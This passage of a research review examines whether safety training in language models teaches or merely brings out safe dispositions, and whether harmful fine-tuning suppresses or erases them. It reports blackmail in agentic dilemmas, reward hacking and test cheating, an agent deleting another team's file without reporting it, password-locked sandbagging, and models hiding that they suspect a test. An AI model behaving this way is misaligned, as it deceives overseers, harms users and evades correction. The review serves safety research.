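| Similar dilemmas, safe actions with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the second row, the model was trained on thousands of examples of almost exactly the right behaviour and barely improved, which is surprising if coverage is thought of as a list of situations. The researchers got the better results in the next two rows by generating responses with extra instructions to think about ethics and openness, then removing those instructions before training. In these responses, the model made the same choices as before but explained what was wrong with the alternative.

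In the last row, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Although nobody asks the model to act, training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. This result depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had revised each answer against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and without that revision the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

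Training directly on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate automated audits of other situations. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same gap between the test and other situations. It had been trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Training on documents about the constitution combined with positive stories also generalised, cutting blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefit of the constitutional documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

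Direct training therefore seems to have taught the model to behave well only in dilemmas of one recognisable type, as goal misgeneralization would predict. Lindsey (2026) says more generally, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Teaching or bringing out?

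Kutasov and colleagues make a good case that Claude 4's training had a gap, but it is less clear that the safety disposition was missing. The 3 million tokens of advice conversations contain no examples of declining to misuse a tool, so the model had to generalise from advising to acting. The conversations may have taught it a general concern for ethics that it had lacked, or they may have made a concern it already had in chat apply more widely. The second reading is close to suppression, and the training result can't rule it out, because further training can repair either kind of failure.

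One of their own findings also points towards suppression. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI another name, although the rate was still high when the name was Claude. Changing the name makes the model less likely to play the character that safety training shaped, even though the situations covered by training stay the same. This resembles the earlier case of a prompt that displaces the careful assistant. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The safe tendencies seem to belong partly to a character that the model doesn't always adopt.

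Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied the same blackmail scenario in Google's Gemini and traced the behaviour largely to the "teacher", an earlier model whose answers Gemini had imitated in supervised fine-tuning. For some small sets of prompts, taking the answers from a different teacher removed the blackmail, but leaving those prompts out did not. In Engels and Nanda's account, Gemini inherited the behaviour from training data that looked harmless, rather than through a gap in its training. But the new teacher's answers may instead have removed the blackmail by supplying something that the rest of the training lacked. Since the two studies examined different models, both diagnoses could be correct.

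Training on documents has not always carried over either. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained models on documents about AIs behaving well or badly, before training them in reasoning. The documents about bad behaviour made models behave worse on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on the good and the bad documents scored about the same. Kutasov and colleagues used different documents, a different model and different follow-up training, which may explain the conflicting results. Still, the success with Claude may not transfer.

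*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. AI agents devised training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each trial used about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once, which may have favoured broader solutions than training against a single test. Such broad effects from so little training suggest that it drew on tendencies the models already had, but without a control model this is a guess.

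### Languages and longer conversations

Safety training may also fail to cover some languages or conversation lengths, and a model's behaviour in these cases is particularly easy to misread on its own. If a model refuses less often in a rarely used language, it may never have learned to refuse in that language, or it may not process the request well enough to detect the harm. It may also detect the harm and still not refuse, which is the only one of these explanations that could be suppression.

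Frank found that GLM-Z1 refuses some political questions only in Chinese, which suggests that its disposition to refuse them is tied to one language. Its developers may never have wanted it to refuse them in English. Developers presumably want models to refuse dangerous requests in every language, but a model whose disposition to refuse was tied to the language of its training examples would fail to refuse such requests in other languages.

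In a long conversation, a harmful purpose may emerge gradually without any single message being alarming. Most of the chat exercises that Kutasov and colleagues started from put a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt directly in the user's message, with few or no other instructions. A model could learn from these to check each message for harm without learning to track where a conversation is going. Similarly, SEAM's computer-using agents were much less likely to stop when the relevant fact was several screens back. That looks more like a failure to use earlier information than a missing rule about harm, so more examples of refusal might not help.

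### Cheating

Most of this evidence concerns refusal, but agents can misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In reward hacking, a model cheats on a task to pass an automated check. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

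These rates don't establish the cause of the cheating. A model that cheats in most runs may never have learned to respect the purpose of a task when it works alone. It may have learned this but have a stronger tendency to pass the check. Training may also have taught it to cheat, since reinforcement learning that rewards passing a test will also reward passing it dishonestly. This last possibility rarely arises in refusal training, because developers don't normally reward a model for harmful answers.

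Behavioural experiments narrow the options a little. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 attempts audited individually. Explicit rules against cheating, with a warning that it would mean automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, although four models cheated more. The models could therefore have avoided most of the cheating. But a model with no disposition towards honest work could also obey the rules because it follows instructions, so the reduction isn't good evidence that such a disposition had been suppressed.

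*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. Seeing an example does not retrain a model, so whatever kept these agents honest when alone was presumably still in their weights. The input may have suppressed it, but the results would look the same if the models had learned to be honest only when nothing around them suggested that cheating was normal.

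Researchers would have to look inside the models to decide between these, and Anthropic has begun work of this general kind. Lindsey describes investigations into why Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. A tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences may help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool, used before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. That matters for any measure of cheating, because a model might behave honestly only when it suspects a test.

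Knowing what a model was thinking when it cheated would not show whether it had ever learned to act honestly in that situation. To find out, researchers can compare it with a copy saved before the reinforcement learning that rewarded passing checks. If the earlier copy could do the same tasks and did them honestly, the model had been honest before, and this training could have suppressed or erased that honesty. If the earlier copy cheated just as readily, the later model probably never learned to be honest in such situations.

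## What remains of safety after harmful fine-tuning

Researchers who make a safe model unsafe by fine-tuning it can compare it with the original. The original refused harmful requests, so it had a safety disposition, which fine-tuning must have either erased or left in place but suppressed. Erasure is more plausible here than with jailbreaks, because fine-tuning changes the weights that produced the refusals. Erasure could also be partial, since training might destroy the connection between harm recognition and refusal but leave the recognition itself intact.

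### Refusal weakens, recognition stays

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when every training example is harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data still represented harmfulness. They trained probes on the eight original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. These probes could work only if the fine-tuned models still represented harmfulness in much the same way, whereas success with newly trained probes would have shown only that the information was still somewhere in the activations.

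In 84 of the models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, and one model answered 91.7% of them. To measure what the probes could still detect, Cao and colleagues divided the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests by the spread of the scores. If this figure fell from 6 to 2.3, for example, the model would have retained 0.38 of the original separation. The medians were as follows:

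| Position of the probe | Models that kept refusing | Models whose refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |

The models therefore still represented harm at the end of a request, but by the start of the answer, they represented harmful requests more like harmless ones. This shift was largest for the requests that a model went on to answer. The original model's scores barely predicted which requests these would be, so the training did more than make models answer requests that were already borderline.

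These results count against the simplest form of erasure, in which a model loses the ability to recognise harmful requests. They don't show that the disposition to refuse survived, because base models also recognise harm. The training may have suppressed or destroyed the link between recognition and refusal, and Cao and colleagues left open whether the surviving signal could restore refusal. Recognition may also have been partly damaged, since the weakened models retained 84% of the separation at the end of the request when tested on requests from sources absent from the probes' training data.

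Harmful fine-tuning seems to have a similar effect. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that probes trained before fine-tuning still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones after it, but work better with a new threshold. Resetting the threshold doesn't change the model, so it gives no reason to think the model would refuse again.

### Three unsafe models with nearly the same score

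Two models can be equally harmful but have lost different parts of their alignment. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made three unsafe versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one to imitate harmful answers, trained another with rewards for producing them, and edited the weights of the third to remove a refusal feature. An AI judge rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and every version scored close to 5.

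The researchers then had the models rate harmful requests instead of answering them. The ratings covered how far each request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it sought. The reward-trained versions gave much the same ratings as the originals, although they answered such requests when asked directly. The imitation-trained versions' ratings collapsed. Removing the refusal feature had little effect on Llama's ratings but lowered Qwen's.

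Kabir and Tiganj compared the models internally by looking at which requests had similar activations. For one of their two measures, they listed how different the activations were for every pair of requests, then correlated one model's list with another's. Two models can match on this measure even if all of one model's activations are rotated, as long as the same requests stay close together. The reward-trained versions stayed closest to the originals and differed mainly in the later layers, while the imitation-trained versions changed most.

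The researchers also tried to repair refusal. For each request, they measured the projection of the original model's activation onto its refusal direction, then adjusted the unsafe model's activation towards the same projection. In the earlier two-number example, suppose the unsafe model's activation is (1, −0.5), which has a projection of 0.2 onto (0.6, 0.8), and the original model's projection is 2. Adding 1.8 times the direction gives (2.08, 0.94), which has a projection of 2, and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to the direction unchanged.

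| | Trained with rewards | Trained by imitation | Refusal feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging harm | Close to the original | Collapsed | Close to the original in Llama, weaker in Qwen |
| Similarity to the original | High | Low | Varied between the two models |
| Recovery after repair | Partial | Almost none | Strong |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that removing the feature suppresses refusal locally, and that reward training mostly preserves the model's representation of safety but redirects its behaviour. They think imitation training does broad, hard-to-repair damage that comes close to erasure.

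The repair test is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Putting back a feature that the researchers had just removed nearly undoes the edit, so we should expect a strong recovery. The repair also copies its target from a model that still refuses, and that target varies by request. The repair can therefore supply information about what to refuse, which a constant push cannot, and it might have worked on a model that never had any safety training. The failed repair is also ambiguous, because imitation training may have rotated the refusal direction. In that case, restoring the old direction would do little even if the disposition had survived.

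The imitation-trained models had also lost abilities unrelated to safety. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, and its instruction-following score from 60.3% to 23.6%. Llama may have failed to judge harm simply because it could no longer handle the task. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen, which still solved 74.6% of the mathematics problems, down from 83.8%, although its instruction-following declined just as badly.

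Some of this damage may come from how Kabir and Tiganj trained the models rather than from imitation itself. When they stopped imitation training early, the models complied noticeably less than the reward-trained ones, and when they continued, the models deteriorated. The two kinds of training also differed in learning rate and number of updates. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge these differences, and that they tested only two small models and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. They also acknowledge that their similarity and repair tests alone can't establish whether a model's representation of safety has survived.

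*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a single safe example returned harmfully fine-tuned models to their original level of safety, regardless of how many harmful examples they had been trained on. A little training may therefore restore safety even when a change along one direction doesn't, which is a further reason not to equate a failed repair with erasure.

### Asking the models to reflect

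Kabir and Tiganj also tried a repair that changed only the prompt. Before answering, the model had to consider whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse, and whether an answer would enable harm. The average harmfulness scores fell as follows:

| Model and training | Direct request | With safety reflection | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rewards | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
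| Qwen, imitation | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama, rewards | 5.00 | 2.70 | 2.30 |
| Llama, imitation | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Kabir and Tiganj write that the imitation-trained models barely responded to reflection because they had lost the internal representation of harm. The Qwen results fit that claim, but the Llama results contradict it. Llama's imitation-trained version responded slightly more than its reward-trained version and ended with a lower score. If responding to reflection is a sign that safety has survived, then in Llama at least as much safety survived imitation training as survived reward training.

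The damage to the imitation-trained Llama may also partly explain its lower score, since confused answers are of little use to anyone seeking to do harm. In a separate test, 67% of its compliant answers were valid, compared with 82% for the reward-trained version. If confusion did lower the score, the score is weak evidence about safety, and the reflection test still does not distinguish the two kinds of training in Llama.

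The result for reward-trained Qwen is much clearer. Changing the prompt took its score from the highest possible to the lowest, so the model must still be able to recognise harm and refuse. But the prompt is close to an explicit instruction, and a model without safety training might also refuse if given it. Kabir and Tiganj didn't test such a model, so their result shows that Qwen could still refuse after reward training, but not that a disposition to refuse survived.

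Reward training seems to have produced a general tendency to go along with the user, which might be what overrules refusal in these models. The trained models also claimed to have carried out actions they had no means of performing. When asked about things that don't exist, the original Llama accepted the false premise in 16% of cases and the reward-trained version in 97%. Rewarding the model for admitting its limits then reduced false acceptance to 2%, but compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%. A developer could therefore correct the false acceptance and leave the harmful compliance almost unchanged.

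A model's description of itself cannot replace these tests. In the published examples, the unsafe Qwen versions generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests. The Llama versions more often described themselves as unusually compliant, but so did the original Llama, even though it wasn't unusually compliant.

### Emergent misalignment

Reward training on one category of harm made Kabir and Tiganj's models comply with requests from 16 categories. Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, an even wider effect in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws and found that it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

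Emergent misalignment has little to do with refusal. Researchers test for it mainly with harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that a misaligned Qwen model's responses to harmful requests remained largely unaffected. A model can therefore lose its tendency to answer ordinary questions without malice while still refusing to help with crimes.

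In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They measured how strongly each of 2.1 million features responded to the same prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning. They then took the 1,000 features whose responses increased most and used steering to find the ten with the most control over misalignment.

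The most influential feature was the "toxic persona". In text like that used for pretraining, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it caused misalignment, while steering the misaligned models away from it reduced their misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that models pick up patterns of behaviour from text and can act like different types of people, some helpful and honest, others careless or misleading.

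Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Emergent misalignment therefore can't just be the undoing of refusal training. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad answers referred in their written reasoning to personas other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy persona", which is consistent with a change of character.

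### Re-alignment and what it leaves behind

Wang and colleagues found that re-alignment needed little training. They started with a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of flawed code and trained it on secure code. Misalignment fell to 0.1% within 35 steps. The paper gives this as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four examples each would make 140. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

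This is what we would expect if fine-tuning had suppressed good behaviour. A few correct answers about health can hardly teach a model not to recommend crimes or praise dictators, so the model must still have had most of what it needed to behave well. But re-alignment can suppress behaviour too. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from another subject mainly stop the misbehaviour from spreading, while examples from the original subject do more to reverse the harmful training.

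*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a re-aligned model could still misbehave in certain contexts. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on flawed code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless chat. It gave almost no misaligned answers in standard tests. When prompted to answer in a code-like format that resembled the flawed training data, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave none in the same test.

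The effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the flawed code and harmless chat in a single round of training. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in standard tests but rose to as much as 25% with the code-like format. These models had learned to behave well in most contexts but differently in contexts that resembled the bad examples. Tests without such contexts would not reveal the problem, so a developer who re-aligns a model needs to test it on prompts that resemble the data that misaligned it.

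### Strengthening the features that training weakened

Harmful fine-tuning weakens some features and strengthens others. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on good advice about the same subject, to discount changes that came from the subject alone. In all four open-weight models they studied, harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened those related to refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

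They then steered the misaligned models to strengthen the weakened features. After training on harmful medical advice, the share of misaligned answers changed as follows:

| Model | Feature strengthened | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Assistant role-claims | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety consent warning | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty markers | 27.50% | 1.25% |

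Each test used eight questions with 30 answers to each, and Llama's misaligned answers fell from 55 to 4 out of 240. In most cases, the features also worked on models trained on harmful legal or security advice, though the security models were harder to re-align.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning had left the models able to give decent answers. They are weaker evidence that each feature is part of the disposition that training suppressed. A claim to be an assistant, a safety warning and a polite expression of doubt have little in common except that careful assistants produce all three. Strengthening any of these features may simply push the model towards a careful assistant's style, as the word "Safety" did at the start of a reasoning model's answer. Vetter and colleagues compared their chosen features with random ones, which almost never caused misalignment in a healthy model,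 but this doesn't show that random features would fail to reverse misalignment.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a similar result. Among the 1,000 features that harmful training had weakened most, several could re-align a misaligned model when strengthened, but many of the most effective ones had only a limited ability to misalign the original model when weakened. Losing a helpful-assistant feature may therefore contribute little to emergent misalignment, even if strengthening it is enough to counteract the misalignment. This makes such features useful for repairing a model but less informative about what went wrong. Swain and Dutta found the reverse for refusal, where disabling one feature often stopped the model from refusing but reactivating one rarely brought refusal back.

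### An effect of answer length

If re-alignment removed the misaligned tendency, a re-aligned model might be harder to misalign a second time. Rao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. The model became misaligned after the harmful advice, then returned to good behaviour within 40 safe examples. When they trained it on the harmful advice again, it stayed aligned, so the small repair seemed to have made it resistant.

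The second round of harmful training hadn't worked because the safe answers were considerably longer than the harmful ones. Once Rao and colleagues gave both sets similar lengths, it did. They don't explain why length mattered so much. It may be that longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 of them amount to more training than 40 short ones.

Matching the lengths may also have slowed re-alignment, but this is less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* states in its abstract that the rapid re-alignment largely disappeared, but its results section still describes re-alignment soon after the correction. The loss of resistance is better supported, though the evidence comes from one model and mainly one set of data. This loss also doesn't show that misalignment had persisted beneath the good behaviour, since the original model was vulnerable to the same training. Showing that would require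 evidence that the re-aligned model became misaligned faster than the original had.

Wang and colleagues used a different model and found that two unrelated kinds of safe data worked, so the problem with this result doesn't necessarily invalidate theirs. But anyone who counts the examples needed for re-alignment should first match the answers for length.

### Persona selection and persona collapse

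Researchers disagree about what happens to the assistant's good behaviour while the model is misaligned. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on bad examples would shift the model towards a darker character it could already play. The careful assistant would still be available, so this account treats good behaviour as suppressed.

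*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart and play them consistently. Such damage would be closer to erasure. The paper doesn't treat the accounts as mutually exclusive, since a model could both move towards a darker character and become worse at playing every character.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the darker character in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read each answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described them as careful. Because the answer was the same both times, any difference in the model's activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The directions that captured this difference overlapped across four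 unrelated topics far more than chance would predict.

Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned without any fine-tuning. The original model could evidently already represent something that produces broad misbehaviour, as the selection account predicts.

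But the model in the removal experiment also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained to give, so it may have avoided broad misalignment because the harmful training failed altogether. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice on one subject may itself be part of the darker persona. That would explain the result, but it is hard to distinguish from a general failure to learn. The study also began with a model trained as an assistant, so it can't show that the persona came from pretraining.

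Evidence about the origin of this misalignment is mixed. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found many about villains, domination and coercion. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably misalign the models. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI model had written from the same material was more successful, which suggests that content alone is not enough to cause misalignment.

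Removing the persona directions after harmful training cut misalignment by only about a third, much less than removing them during training. Nadaf also tried to edit the directions out of the weights permanently, then measured how strong a push along them would bring the misbehaviour back. If the edit had removed the tendency to misbehave, the model should have needed a stronger push than before. The misbehaviour returned at the same strength, so the tendency was still there. The same reasoning could apply to a safety disposition, using a push towards refusal instead.

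Costa and Vicente's evidence comes mainly from role-play. They had models answer 30 questions about moral values while playing each of 100 characters, and repeated every question ten times. They compared models trained on flawed code with the original models and with models trained on secure code. In GPT-4o, the characters became cruder after either kind of training, as the share of answers at the ends of the rating scale rose from 19% to 48% with secure code and to 73% with flawed code.

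The fine-tuned models also became less consistent. Across four models, a measure of how consistently a character answered fell by 75% after training on flawed code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. A broad loss of ability doesn't explain the rest, because the misaligned models showed no clear decline on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

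To look for collapse inside Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente measured how many directions the activations for different characters varied along. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along separate directions, the effective number of directions is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Four directions with a variance of 1 each give 16/4 = 4. If one of them has a variance of 7, the result is 100/52, or about 1.9, because most of the variation lies along that direction. In the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower in the misaligned model than in the original. That drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the drop in the model trained on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only about half a percentage point. If the characters did collapse, the internal change was small and mostly near the output.

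The researchers' best evidence against selection alone is that the misaligned models answer differently from the toxic characters the original models played. Those characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. The misaligned models, answering as themselves, mostly rated these highly, along with nearly everything else. Switching to one of those characters would not produce that pattern, although the models might have switched to a kind of character the researchers didn't test.

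The speed of re-alignment fits selection better, since a few examples about secure code or health could hardly rebuild a whole range of characters. But the re-alignment tests covered only the model's answers as an assistant. A re-aligned model might pass them and still play other characters crudely, and Costa and Vicente don't report repeating their questionnaire on such a model. If the other characters recovered along with the assistant, the harmful training had not destroyed the model's ability to play them.

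## How much retraining brings a behaviour back

After harmful training, GPT-4o was re-aligned with about 120 examples of secure code, and that speed suggested its good behaviour had survived. In relearning tests, researchers likewise retrain a model briefly and treat a quick recovery as evidence that it already had most of what it needed, because building a behaviour from nothing should take longer. But there is no obvious standard for "quick". The number of examples or steps doesn't show how much the model had to learn, because some examples teach more than others, longer answers give the model more to learn from, and a higher learning rate can reduce the number of steps.

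### Measuring learning in bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* offers a more exact measure. It separates elicitation, which brings out a behaviour the model already has the means to produce, from teaching, which adds structure the model lacked. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two, because a model with a hidden ability and one without it may have matching scores both before and after training.

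The measure uses the ordinary training loss, −log P, with a base-2 logarithm so that the unit is the bit. A model that gives the correct answer a 50% chance has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it about 97% has a loss of 0.05 bits. The paper explains the unit by imagining that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time in a code based on the model's predictions, so answers that the model gave a higher probability take fewer bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the losses on each example, measured before the model trains on that example.

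Even the finished model would leave some uncertainty about new answers, and excess description length (EDL) subtracts that remainder:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example before the model learns from it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Developers often go through the same examples several times, but the sum includes only the losses from the first pass.

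Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and both start with a loss of 1 bit per example and end at 0.05. In the first, the loss drops to 0.05 after a single example, so the losses add up to 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.05 = 5 leaves an EDL of 0.95 bits, which looks like elicitation. In the second, the loss falls in a straight line, so it averages 0.525 and adds up to 52.5 bits. Subtracting 5 leaves an EDL of 47.5 bits, which looks like teaching. The second model took in 50 times as much information as the first.

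A single total can still mislead if training stops early:

| Loss | EDL after 10 examples | Per example, after 10 | EDL after 100 examples | Per example, after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls after one example | 0.95 bits | 0.095 | 0.95 bits | 0.0095 |
| Falls in a straight line | 0.53 bits | 0.053 | 47.5 bits | 0.475 |

After 10 examples, teaching has the lower total EDL, but only because the model has learned so little that its loss is still 0.90. A low EDL suggests elicitation only if performance has also improved a lot. The trend in EDL per example is more informative, because it shrinks during elicitation as later examples add nothing new, but can rise at first during teaching.

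The paper explains this rise with a task made up of K separate concepts, each of which the model must see at least once. If learning a concept saves Δ bits on every later example of it, the expected EDL per example is approximately

(KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 50 concepts and a saving of 1 bit, this gives 0.09 bits after 10 examples, 0.30 after 90 and 0.10 after 500. The figure is low after 10 examples because the few concepts the model has learned apply to few new examples. It is low again after 500 because most examples repeat concepts the model has already learned.

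A single example can be enough to elicit a behaviour if the model only has to find out which of several tasks to do. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one worked example shows which is wanted. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average, but an unexpected one can carry more. If a model gives equal weight to eight rules and only one predicts "yes", then a "yes" has a loss of three bits and eliminates the other seven.

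EDL usefully excludes memorisation that doesn't help the model predict new answers. If the answers are coin flips, a model can memorise all 100 of them and still have a loss of at least 1 bit on each new one, so its expected EDL is about zero. But EDL depends on the training procedure. A much lower learning rate could turn a sudden drop into a gradual one and make elicitation look like teaching, so comparisons have to use the same procedure. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

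### Abilities known to be there

*Bits That Count* (2026), a companion paper presented at ICML, applies the measure to real models. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. The pattern held across several model families and on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

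Comparisons like these usually have to assume which abilities a model already has, but controlled experiments avoid this by changing what the model knows beforehand. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* previews an experiment in which researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication before measuring how it learned a related task. This cut the information the model needed by a factor of 10 to 100, and the results changed from the pattern seen in teaching to the one seen in elicitation. Because the task itself stayed the same, this is good evidence that EDL depends on prior knowledge as well as difficulty.

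Another approach limits how much a model can store while it trains. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. That leaves very little room for a new skill, so most of the skill must have come from the rest of the network. But part of the gap may be due to format. A pretrained model that knows an answer can still lose marks for not stating it in the expected way, and learning the expected format takes little information.

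In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In one case, a model with 7 billion weights wrote code as badly as one with 1 billion unless it received the password. The researchers knew the ability was still there because the password brought it out. They then tried to recover it by fine-tuning without the password.

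For tasks with long answers, such as programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is more informative and harder to memorise than a single letter, which fits the fact that a choice among four options carries at most two bits on average. Since it took hundreds of examples to recover an ability that was certainly present, no fixed number can mark the border between elicitation and teaching.

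Training on demonstrations of one kind of problem also restored the models' performance on other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with different passwords. The locking had apparently taught the models something like a general habit of performing badly, which retraining removed as a whole. Recovery was less complete when the demonstrations were poor or hard for the model to imitate. One model trained on reference explanations of programming errors still explained errors much less well than it did when given the password.

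Whether a hidden ability can be recovered depends heavily on the method, as tests with harder locks show. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) locked models using circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles the activations behind chosen outputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the hidden ability but steering could not, and the same was true of ordinary password-locked models. On programming tasks with the harder lock, only fine-tuning worked. The ability was present in every case, so a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that something is missing, as are some of the failed attempts to restore refusal.

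These experiments show that hidden abilities usually return quickly. A relearning test is useful only if absent abilities take longer to learn, and password-locking doesn't test that. The multiplication experiment is better evidence because it compares the same task with and without the relevant knowledge.

### Why dispositions are different

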